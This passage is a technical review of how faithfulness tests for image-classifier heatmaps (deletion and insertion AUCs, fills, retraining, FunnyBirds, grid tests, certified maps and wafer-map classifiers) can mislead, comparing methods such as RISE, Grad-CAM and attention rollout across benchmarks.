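The same fill can also affect two networks very differently. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed patches 16 pixels wide from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for a ResNet-50 but left them out of the input for a small vision transformer.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches in a picture of a flatworm, the ResNet labelled it a crossword puzzle. Across the dataset, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They call this missingness bias. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction,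 and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

A convolutional network responds to the edges of the black squares as it would to any other pattern, whereas a vision transformer can process only the remaining patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) concludes that discarding patches causes no missingness bias. Jain and colleagues say more cautiously that it "substantially mitigates" the bias.

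The transformer's advantage comes from leaving patches out, and it can lose that advantage when the tester covers them with black squares instead. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

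They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on complete images. If $q_c$ is the share of masked images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $p_c$ is the share of complete images, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a network predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The bias can be above zero even if the network has made no mistake, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the mask hides the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also tried keeping the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, and the shift towards "healthy" remained.

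These differences make it risky to compare a heatmap for a convolutional network with one for a transformer. If both tests use black squares, the scores depend on how black squares affect each network as well as on the heatmaps. If the tester uses black squares for one network and leaves out patches for the other, the scores come from different tests. It is safer to compare explanation methods on the same network, with a random removal order as the baseline.

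Even then, the fill can hide differences between heatmaps. Jain and colleagues scored patches with LIME, removed the highest-scoring ones and counted how many images kept their predicted class. They tested a ResNet and a transformer, each with its own LIME heatmaps, those from a second network of the same design, those from the other architecture, and random ones. On the ResNet, removing patches changed the predictions at about the same rate whichever heatmaps were used. On the transformer, its own heatmaps led to the most changed predictions, followed by those from the second transformer.

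Black patches may explain the ResNet result, either because they made the test unreliable or because they distorted LIME's heatmaps, which are also made by hiding patches. Jain and colleagues found that LIME heatmaps made for the ResNet with different fill colours agreed little better than random ones, so the heatmaps were at least part of the problem.

Comparisons between networks can also depend on the order in which parts of an image appear. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) ranked 72 classifiers twice by how strongly they reacted to a change of background. The whole picture emerged gradually from a blurred one in the first version and appeared region by region in the second. The final images were identical, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.17 for one type of background change and 0.26 for another.

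### The effect of confidence

Lower probabilities improve the deletion AUC and worsen the insertion AUC, as the comparison of VGG16 with ResNet-50 suggested. In the earlier example with four regions, halving every probability lowers the deletion AUC for the correct order from 0.25 to 0.125 and the insertion AUC from 0.75 to 0.375, although the heatmap is equally accurate.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, found this effect in practice when they compared five ordinary convolutional networks with versions trained on images deliberately altered to fool them. On images they classified correctly, the ordinary networks had average confidences of 0.78 to 0.90, and those trained on altered images 0.41 to 0.66. The less confident networks always did better on deletion and worse on insertion.

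Average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average deletion AUC across the networks, and the correlation across individual images was 0.78. The two AUCs had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, so a heatmap that scored well on insertion usually scored poorly on deletion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either AUC to compare networks that differ in confidence.

Dividing each curve by its starting probability fixes the example above, but only partly fixes the problem for real networks because softmax is not linear. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and "wolf" leads by 4 logits at first, by 2 after one removal, and by 0 after another. The probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. If a developer halves all the logits, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the probabilities become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. After division by the starting value, the middle points still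 differ, at 0.90 and 0.83.

### Is the test circular for RISE?

RISE and the deletion test both hide parts of an image, often with the same fill, and record the classifier's output. This arguably gives RISE an unfair advantage over methods such as Grad-CAM, which don't use masked images.

The main danger is that the same artefact can affect both the heatmap and the test. Suppose the sky in a wolf photo contains no evidence for "wolf", but covering it with a black patch makes the network predict "maze". RISE then gives the sky a high score because the wolf probability is higher when the sky is visible. The deletion test removes the sky early, the wolf probability falls, and RISE gets a good score.

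Lei You's results show how much an explanation method can gain by removing pixels the same way the test does. One of his tests divides ImageNet photographs into 16 patches, deletes one patch at a time, and correlates the heatmap's ranking with the resulting drops. KernelSHAP queried the network with the same kind of patch deletion, so Lei You listed it separately from the other methods. It reached a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.24 for integrated gradients. On synthetic bird images, where the test replaced parts of the bird instead, KernelSHAP scored 0.30, no better than RISE. The two tests also used different images, so the change in removal method may not explain the whole difference.

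A defender of RISE could argue that behavioural faithfulness means predicting the effects of removal. If a user wants to know what happens when parts of the image turn black, a method that measures exactly this has a legitimate advantage. RISE also has to generalise from its measurements, because its masks hide a random half of the image, whereas deletion starts from the complete image and removes pixels in one particular order.

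Masking doesn't guarantee a good score either. RISE scored only 0.18 on Lei You's patch test, though with just 512 masks. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) tested eight methods on a ResNet-50. RISE came sixth on deletion, and integrated gradients, which uses gradients rather than masks, came first.

Both sides have a point, and the practical answer is to test a heatmap with fills that were not used to make it, much as developers test a classifier on images outside its training set. If RISE makes a heatmap with black masks and the heatmap scores well with black, blurred and mean-colour fills, it reflects something more general than the classifier's reaction to black. If it scores well only with black, it may still describe that reaction correctly, but it is weak evidence about what the classifier uses in ordinary photographs.

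### Retraining the network

In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy drops. The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so the drop can no longer be explained by such images being unfamiliar.

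However, ROAR measures a different network from the one that needs explaining. Suppose either of two patches of snow is enough to identify a wolf, and the original classifier uses only the first. If a heatmap correctly highlights the first patch, ROAR removes it. The new network can then learn to use the second patch and lose no accuracy, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap always highlights the whole animal, removing those pixels leaves a wolf-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise wolves by the hole. ROAR also takes a lot of compute. With nine methods, 12 networks and three levels of removal, it would require training 324 networks, so Nourelahi and colleagues left it out of their study.

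Training one network on randomly masked images takes less compute, because the same network can test every method. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, removing patches changed its predictions much less often. Its LIME heatmaps now beat the other three sets. Hesse and colleagues use a similar idea with their synthetic birds.

A network trained with random masking may rely on different evidence from the original, because the masking encourages it not to depend on any single region. The tests would then be run on the wrong network if the goal is to check a classifier already in use. This problem doesn't arise if a developer trains the classifier with masking before putting it to use.

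Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's logits instead of retraining it. They fit a linear formula, $Wz + b$, to the logits $z$ for masked images so that the corrected prediction matches the one for the complete image. This often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. But the formula is fitted to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so it could hide a real loss of evidence along with the bias. The heatmap also explains the corrected classifier rather than the original.

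### Better fills

ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If the neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. For example, if two missing pixels $a$ and $b$ lie in a row between pixels with brightness 0 and 0.9, then $a = b/2$ and $b = (a + 0.9)/2$, which gives 0.3 and 0.6. The smooth transition makes the outline of the removed area harder to see, so its shape reveals less about the class.

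Vandersmissen and Oramas calculated ROAD scores as well as the two AUCs. Lower values are better for ROAD, as they are for deletion.

| Method | Insertion (rank of 8) | Deletion (rank of 8) | ROAD (rank of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 (1) | 0.134 (6) | 0.170 (2) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 (3) | 0.169 (7) | 0.201 (4) |
| Occlusion | 0.501 (6) | 0.088 (3) | 0.238 (6) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 (7) | 0.059 (1) | 0.292 (7) |

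Integrated gradients falls from first place on deletion to seventh on ROAD, probably because its highest scores are scattered over many single pixels. Replacing those pixels with a fixed colour leaves a speckled image that disrupts the network's prediction, whereas ROAD can largely restore them from their neighbours. RISE's highest scores cover large connected areas, which ROAD cannot restore. ROAD therefore reduces the bias caused by fixed-colour replacement but may favour smooth heatmaps, and a large area filled by interpolation still looks blurred.

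Generative models can replace the removed pixels with realistic content, but that content may itself contain evidence the classifier uses. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with the classifier that recognises wolves by snow. If a faithful heatmap highlights the snow, the generative model may replace it with more snow, and the classifier's output will not change. An unfaithful heatmap that highlights the animal may cause the generative model to fill that space with snow, adding evidence for "wolf".

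Picard and colleagues found that the standard fills that removed more information also made the image less like the network's training images. They propose a fill designed for each network, an image optimised to make all the features entering the last layer zero. This fill balanced these two effects better than the standard fills did, but it requires access to the network's internals, and the optimisation may not find the best image.

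A simpler precaution is to choose several fills in advance and report the results for each. On wafer maps, which show the positions of defects on silicon wafers, Jia and colleagues' ranking reverses under a blurred fill, and an average over fills would hide such a reversal. Picard and colleagues tested symmetric relevance gain, which is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC, with 12 methods and 10 fills, and the ranking still depended on the fill. Agreement across fills is stronger evidence than a single score, but all the fills may share a bias, as they seem to at the start of insertion.

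### How far the measures disagree

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) scored 14 existing methods on ten faithfulness measures. The table gives the scores of seven of these methods for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The faithfulness estimate is a correlation, so higher is better.

| Method | Insertion (rank of 14) | Deletion (rank of 14) | Faithfulness estimate (rank of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
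| LIME | 0.562 (1) | 0.169 (11) | 0.202 (6) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.526 (2) | 0.232 (12) | 0.181 (8) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.513 (3) | 0.250 (13) | 0.066 (11) |
| Occlusion | 0.507 (4) | 0.285 (14) | 0.053 (12) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.450 (5) | 0.096 (4) | 0.345 (1) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.368 (10) | 0.078 (1) | 0.244 (4) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.367 (11) | 0.088 (2) | 0.199 (7) |

The four best methods on insertion are the four worst on deletion. LIME scores highest on insertion even though it used only ten masked images per explanation, which is far too few for a reliable heatmap. This suggests that its insertion score reflects something other than faithfulness. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the layers, is the only method in the table that does fairly well on all three measures.

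The two benchmarks also produced conflicting results. Both tested Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. Vandersmissen and Oramas ranked it near the top on insertion and near the bottom on deletion, while Guo and colleagues found the opposite. Occlusion's rankings also differed between the two. The studies compared different sets of methods and used different settings, so the cause is hard to identify, but a method's rank in one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank in another.

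Guo and colleagues combine the ten measures by averaging each method's ranks. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 measures, warns that averaging can worsen the bias from selecting particular measures. Guo and colleagues' own method, DeepFaith, comes first on average, but this result is also circular in a new way, because they trained DeepFaith on heatmaps that had passed a filter based on the same ten measures.

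They also prove that a heatmap would be optimal on all ten measures if its scores gave the best possible correlation with the drops in output for every collection of hidden regions. Such a heatmap does not always exist. In the earlier classifier, either patch of snow, A or B, is enough for the prediction, and the sky, C, is irrelevant. Hiding A has no effect, and neither does hiding A and C together, so a perfect correlation requires C to score zero. Hiding any one region alone has no effect either, so A and B must have the same score as C. All three scores are then zero, even though hiding A and B together destroys the prediction.

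## What do tests with known answers show?

When two faithfulness measures disagree about a heatmap, there is usually no independent way to tell which is right. Researchers have therefore built test cases in which they already know part of the answer. Some train the network on images with missing regions, so that removing a region no longer produces a kind of image the network wasn't trained on. Others rebuild the network so that parts of the image cannot affect the class score.

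### Birds with removable parts

For FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species. All the birds share one body but can differ in their beak (4 versions), wings (6), feet (4), eyes (3) and tail (9). These parts allow 2,592 combinations, from which the researchers picked 50 at random as the species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

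Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of the bird's five parts, from none to all, in half of the training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the label gave each of those species equal probability. An image of a bird without a tail is therefore similar to images the networks were trained on.

They tested 24 pairs of network and explanation method, adding up the heatmap's values within each part, and scored three qualities from 0 to 1:

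- Completeness measures whether the explanation selects the parts that matter. Half of the score comes from three checks: whether the selected parts include enough to identify the species, whether keeping only these parts preserves the prediction, and whether removing them changes it. The other half penalises selecting irrelevant parts or background objects.
- Correctness is the closest of the three to behavioural faithfulness. The tester removes one part at a time and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between the drops in the logit and the heatmap's scores for the parts. The final score is $(1 + \bar{\rho})/2$, where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over all images, so a random heatmap gets about 0.5. If a heatmap swaps the two most important parts and ranks the other three correctly, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.
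- Contrastivity measures whether the heatmap changes with the class. The tester picks two other species that each share two different parts with the bird, and checks that the heatmap for each species favours the parts belonging to it. Guessing again gives 0.5.

| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
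| ProtoPNet (before correction) | Built-in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Vision transformer | Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | – |
| Vision transformer | Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer | LIME | 0.90 | – | – |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
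| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

BagNet had the best average over the three qualities, but RISE on the vision transformer had the highest correctness. Its lead over BagNet and rollout is only 0.03, and retraining a network changed correctness by up to 0.03 for the two gradient-based methods that Hesse and colleagues rechecked. RISE's correctness varies much more between networks, falling from 0.79 on the transformer to 0.56 on ResNet-50. A correctness of 0.56 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.12.

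Rollout matched BagNet on correctness despite its crude assumptions, but rollout has no contrastivity score because it gives the same map for every class. LIME has only a completeness score because Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a yes-or-no selection of regions. The overall averages, 0.52 for rollout and about 0.3 for LIME, are misleading because they count missing scores as zero.

### The correction for prototype networks

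ProtoPNet's published correctness of 0.24 is far below chance, which would mean that its explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse order. Hesse and colleagues attributed this to poor localisation and to matches that make little sense to people. Of 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet matched to a prototype, 26% touched no part of the bird except perhaps its body, and only 51% shared a type of part with the prototype.

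Opłatek and colleagues objected to how the framework converted ProtoPNet's matches into part scores. The framework filled a box around each match with a single value but used pixel-by-pixel values for heatmaps. They reimplemented the test, trained their own networks and replaced the boxes with summed similarity maps, which gave a correctness of 0.73. They initially attributed the whole improvement to the maps.

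When Hesse and colleagues later released their code, Opłatek and colleagues found an error in it. Fixing the error raised the original network's correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 with the boxes unchanged, and switching from boxes to similarity maps raised it to 0.83. The same two changes raised contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56 and then to 0.64, while completeness stayed at about 0.75. The software error accounted for most of the low correctness score, although the objection to boxes was reasonable.

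ProtoPNet's corrected score of 0.83 is higher than any correctness score in the table above, but its contrastivity is still far below BagNet's 0.99, so its maps often fail to separate the evidence for different species. Its high correctness may also depend on the underlying network. In Opłatek and colleagues' own experiments, correctness was 0.73 with ResNet-50 but 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169, no better than chance.

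*SIC* (2025), which introduces another classifier that compares images with stored examples, still reports the old ProtoPNet scores of 0.24 for correctness and 0.46 for contrastivity. The new classifier's scores are 0.72 and 0.95. With the corrected figures, ProtoPNet would score higher than the new classifier on correctness but lower on contrastivity.

### How well the answers are known

The correctness score treats the drop caused by removing one part as that part's true importance. This works poorly when several parts carry the same information, which is common in FunnyBirds. Consider a bird that has lost its tail. Eight other combinations have the same beak, wings, feet and eyes, and the chance that at least one of them is among the other 49 species is about

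$$49 \times \frac{8}{2591} \approx 0.15$$

The same calculation gives 0.09 for the wings, 0.06 each for the beak and the feet, and 0.04 for the eyes, or about 0.08 on average. So in roughly nine cases out of ten, the four remaining parts still identify the species, and the correct label stays the same. In those cases, a network that had learned the task perfectly would give the species the same probability with or without the removed part. Its logits could still differ, but the test would then rank the parts by differences that don't affect the network's answer.

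The ranking also depends on how a part is "removed". Lei You reran the RISE test with the original settings and got within 0.005 of the published scores on all three networks. Lei You then ranked the parts by how much removing each one changed the output, in either direction. This ranking had a correlation of 0.76 to 1.00 with the original test's answers, depending on the network. When the test instead painted over the parts or replaced their texture, the correlation fell to between 0.28 and 0.39. The networks had seen birds with missing parts in training but not necessarily altered ones, so unfamiliar images may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a high FunnyBirds score mainly shows that a heatmap predicts the effects of one kind of edit.

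Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that cartoon birds do not represent natural images. They tried adding realistic backgrounds and textured parts, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore them. Real photographs pose a further difficulty because their backgrounds often contain evidence that a classifier does use.

### Photographs with one patch missing

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) applied the same idea to ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 16 squares and fine-tuned pretrained networks for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), with one random square blanked out in half of the images. The test blanks out one square at a time, records how much the logit drops, and computes the rank correlation between these drops and the heatmap's totals for the same squares. A random heatmap scores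 about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Unlike ROAR, this test can use one network for every heatmap. The blank square is placed at random, so its position is unrelated to the class.

Fine-tuning could still change what the network relies on. To check this, Hesse and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 gave to the correct class. These differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. When they blanked out the square whose removal did the most damage in each image, the fine-tuned network's accuracy was 54%, compared with 42% for the original.

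The table compares this test with two others that used the original network. One removes squares cumulatively, and the other removes them one at a time. Higher is better in each column, but the first column uses a different scale from the other two.

| Explanation | Cumulative removal, original network | One square, original network | One square, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | – | – | 0.797 |
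| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | – | – | 0.314 |
| Integrated gradients, best version | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE on ResNet-50 | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |

Grad-CAM leads integrated gradients on the original network but falls slightly behind after fine-tuning. RISE does well when the test removes squares cumulatively but poorly when it removes them one at a time. A likely reason is that RISE hides about half the image at once, so its scores describe a region's effect when much else is missing. The network's familiarity with blank squares can't be the main reason, because the drop occurs with or without fine-tuning.

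The ranking of methods hardly depended on the fill when Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned a network for each one. It had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and 0.96 with the ranking for a blurred fill. Picard and colleagues, who used an ordinary ResNet-50, had found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the dependence comes from using fills the network was not trained on.

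The size of the squares matters more. With 64 squares instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the test could barely distinguish them. The test also cannot detect errors within a square.

On photographs, rollout ranked in the middle of the methods tested on a vision transformer, while Chefer and colleagues' method and integrated gradients did best. On FunnyBirds, rollout had scored slightly higher than Chefer and colleagues' method on correctness, but that advantage did not carry over to photographs.

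### Regions that cannot affect the score

Removing a region from an image requires choosing what to put in its place. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) avoided this choice by changing the network instead of the image. They arranged four photographs in a 2×2 grid, as in the grid pointing game, but passed each one separately through the convolutional layers and gave each its own final classifier. The score for the top-left photograph then cannot depend on the other three, so any importance a heatmap assigns to them is wrong.

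The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, so a method that highlights everything resembling a wolf will highlight both wolves, although only one affects the score. Rao and colleagues tested this on VGG11 and ResNet-18 by measuring the share of each heatmap's positive values that fell on the correct photograph.

Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both copies because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has one cell per photograph, with a value of 4 for each wolf and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the others, so its average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by this average and gives both wolves a score of 1. Multiplying cell by cell would give the top-left wolf 4 and the other wolf 0. The same failure could occur in networks with more complicated final layers, but not at the last feature maps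 of an ordinary ResNet-18, where the gradient is the same in every cell.

Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on this test, but only because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is always zero. On ordinary grids, where all four photographs can affect the score, the same methods spread their values almost evenly when applied to the input pixels. Occlusion also did well on the disconnected grids, since covering a disconnected photograph does not change the score.

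RISE did poorly in every setting. Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks and blame the randomness of the masks, but the measure also puts RISE at a disadvantage. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 when the top-left photograph is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, and the masks show each photograph half the time. Without any sampling error, RISE gives the top-left photograph 0.9 and each of the other three the average output, 0.5. The correct photograph then receives

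$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 3 \times 0.5} = 0.375$$

of the total, not much more than the 0.25 that a completely even map would get. The ranking is correct, and subtracting 0.5 from every score would raise the share to 1. A low score on this measure therefore does not prove that RISE has misidentified the relevant region.

Rao and colleagues also point out that methods often explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM usually covers only the steps after the last feature maps, whereas most gradient-based methods cover everything from the pixels onwards. On ordinary grids, integrated gradients performed about as well as Grad-CAM when both started from the last feature maps, so some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from explaining less of the network.

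### Certified heatmaps

A proof can also establish that small changes to the image will not affect a heatmap. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the heatmap to a yes-or-no map of the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%. They then add random noise to the image 100 times and make a new map each time. If they can establish with 99.9% confidence that a pixel gets the same answer in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, they certify it. The threshold $\tau = 0.75$ and a noise level of $\sigma = 0.15$ guarantee that the answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

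$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is the square root of its summed squared pixel differences. The guarantee applies to the combined map, not to the original heatmap.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. They measured the share of pixels they could certify, how many of the certified top pixels fell in the correct cell of a grid, and how quickly the class probability fell as they deleted those pixels. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation balanced the three measures best. When the methods worked from the input pixels, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, while most gradient-based methods had almost none.

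RISE's near-perfect localisation for the top 10% of pixels on ResNet-18 seems to contradict Rao and colleagues' result. Different scoring methods probably explain much of the discrepancy. Anani and colleagues use only the ranking of the pixels, so adding the same constant to every pixel's score doesn't change their result. Combining maps from 100 noisy copies should also reduce RISE's sampling error.

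A certificate does not measure whether a map is faithful. When Anani and colleagues applied plain gradients and guided backpropagation to the last layer of ResNet-18, both produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. They could certify most of these pixels, although the maps located the correct photograph no better than chance. Deleting the pixels still made the probability drop steeply, probably because the grid pattern disrupted the network. The study included no BagNets, B-cos networks or prototype networks.

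### Does an exact sum lead to better scores?

Exactness alone does not determine the score in the ImageNet test. BagNets and B-cos networks both divide the logit exactly among image regions, yet BagNets scored 0.797 and B-cos networks scored 0.314. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, which is exact at the last feature maps except that it drops negative values, scored 0.236.

The likely explanation is that regions interact more in a B-cos network than in a BagNet. Blanking out one of the 16 squares, each 56 pixels wide, leaves most of this BagNet's patch scores unchanged because its patches are only 33 pixels wide. In a B-cos network, blanking out one square can change the contributions of all the others. Because the test removes one region at a time, it suits a network that processes regions separately.

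This property comes with lower accuracy. After fine-tuning, BagNet's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.4%, compared with 75.8% for the B-cos network and 76.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Among the networks that Hesse and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones generally had lower scores for their best available heatmap.

These comparisons also change both the network and the explanation. Neither benchmark applied RISE to a BagNet or a B-cos network. RISE might do well on a BagNet too, because the effect of hiding one region depends little on what else is hidden. The high score therefore shows that BagNets are easy to explain with a heatmap, but not that their built-in heatmap is better than one made by masking.

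In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) compare several explanations on the same B-cos networks, though not RISE. On two B-cos vision transformers, the built-in maps scored 80% and 88% on the grid pointing game, while integrated gradients scored 58% on both. The DAVE method, which averages the network's input-dependent matrix over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, scored 84% and 88%. Its values no longer add up exactly to the logit, but it did slightly better than the built-in map on both networks. The test does not measure accuracy within a photograph, where DAVE may be less accurate.

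## Which explanations score better on classifiers trained from scratch?

Comparing several explanations on the same network helps separate the quality of a heatmap from the quality of the classifier. Jia and colleagues did this with four classifiers of semiconductor wafers, all trained from scratch. For each network, they scored RISE and the method conventionally paired with that architecture. RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores on every network. Among the conventional methods, attention rollout on a vision transformer scored far better than Grad-CAM on the other three networks, but its lead disappeared when the test blurred pixels instead of turning them black.

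### The native-readout hypothesis

The experiment tests Jia and colleagues' native-readout hypothesis, which states that an explanation's faithfulness, as measured by altering the image, is "bounded by its structural distance" from the network's own decision mechanism. They consider an explanation closer if it reads quantities that route information through the network, such as attention matrices, than if it reconstructs importance from gradients. They also consider it closer if it can score small areas of the image separately.

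They derive five predictions:

1. Explanations that read the network directly should have lower deletion AUCs and higher insertion AUCs than those that rely on gradients.
2. The order of the networks by faithfulness should not depend on their order by accuracy.
3. Retraining the networks from different random starting weights should not change the order.
4. RISE, which ignores the inside of the network, should give all four architectures similar scores.
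5. Swin, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid of features, should suit Grad-CAM, as convolutional networks do.

"Bounded" implies an upper limit, which is hard to establish with one matched explainer per architecture. Even if Grad-CAM scores badly, another gradient-based method might score well.

### Four networks and 594 wafer maps each

A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips. Manufacturers test the chips and record the results as a wafer map, a grid in which 0 stands for background, 1 for a working chip and 2 for a failed one. The public dataset WM-811K contains 811,457 maps, of which experts have labelled 172,950 using nine classes. Eight classes are patterns of failed chips, such as a cluster in the centre, a ring around the edge or a scratch. The ninth, "None", accounts for about 85% of the labelled maps.

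Jia and colleagues resized the maps to 64×64 pixels and used 70% of them for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They kept all wafers from one production lot in the same split, because such wafers often share defects. The four networks were a ResNet-18 with added attention modules (CBAM), a DenseNet-121, a small Swin transformer and a small vision transformer (ViT) with patches four pixels wide. They trained each network three times with different random seeds. Swin failed to learn with one seed, reaching a balanced accuracy of only 23%, so they replaced that seed.

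For each trained network, they made heatmaps for 198 test maps, 22 from each class, or 594 per architecture. The deletion test set pixels to zero in 20 steps, and the insertion test started from an image of zeros. They also measured stability, the average similarity between a map's heatmap and the heatmaps for five slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies of the map. A stability of 1 means the heatmap did not change.

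| Network | Matched explainer | Balanced accuracy | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.845 |
| Swin | Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.893 |
| ResNet | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.834 |
| DenseNet | Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.891 |

Rollout's deletion AUC is less than half that of either convolutional network. Removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.36 for the ViT, 0.11 for DenseNet and 0.03 for both ResNet and Swin. Stability does not separate the methods in the same way, and high stability isn't clearly good here because a heatmap that follows the failed chips should change when the wafer rotates.

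Across seeds, each architecture's average deletion score had a standard deviation below 0.02, and the four architectures ranked in the same order every time. Resampling the 594 results gives a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.23 for the ViT and 0.41 to 0.45 for Swin, the next best. As Jia and colleagues point out, these intervals reflect the choice of wafers but not the choice of trained networks, since there were only three networks per architecture. The gap between the ViT and Swin is still much larger than the variation from either source.

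### Did Grad-CAM beat a random order?

Jia and colleagues compared the matched explainers with removing pixels at random, using one seed per architecture. On ResNet, Grad-CAM had a deletion AUC of 0.486, compared with 0.498 for random removal (lower is better). On DenseNet, it did slightly worse than random, with 0.544 against 0.508. On the ViT, Rollout had 0.221 against 0.480. Grad-CAM's ranking was therefore almost useless for finding the pixels that mattered to the two convolutional networks.

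A general difference between the networks in confidence or in sensitivity to black pixels can explain only a small part of rollout's lead. Less confident networks tend to get lower deletion AUCs whatever the heatmap, and the ViT was the least accurate of the four, but its random score was within 0.03 of those for ResNet and DenseNet.

Jia and colleagues rely more on a different check, which uses only the 140 of 198 wafers that all four networks classified correctly. The deletion AUCs were 0.216 for the ViT, 0.452 for Swin, 0.499 for ResNet and 0.554 for DenseNet, almost the same as before. The ViT's mistakes therefore did not produce the gap. Contrary to what they suggest, the check does not remove every effect of accuracy, because two networks can both be right about a wafer while differing in confidence or relying on different chips.

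Blank heatmaps explain little of Grad-CAM's poor result. Grad-CAM often produced maps of zeros for the "None" class, which has no defect pattern to highlight. Without that class, the deletion AUC was 0.163 for the ViT, 0.410 for Swin, 0.466 for ResNet and 0.482 for DenseNet. Jia and colleagues also confirmed that the gradients at the target layers of ResNet and DenseNet were nonzero and that removing Grad-CAM's ReLU barely affected the comparison.

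Grad-CAM does not always score this poorly. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion AUC of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order, averaged over 200 images with a blurred fill. The insertion AUCs were 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for the random order. The difference must come from the wafer networks, the wafer maps or the way Grad-CAM was applied to them.

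### RISE on all four networks

Jia and colleagues then made RISE heatmaps for the same seed of each architecture. The matched scores below are for one seed, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Network | Matched deletion | RISE deletion | Matched insertion | RISE insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
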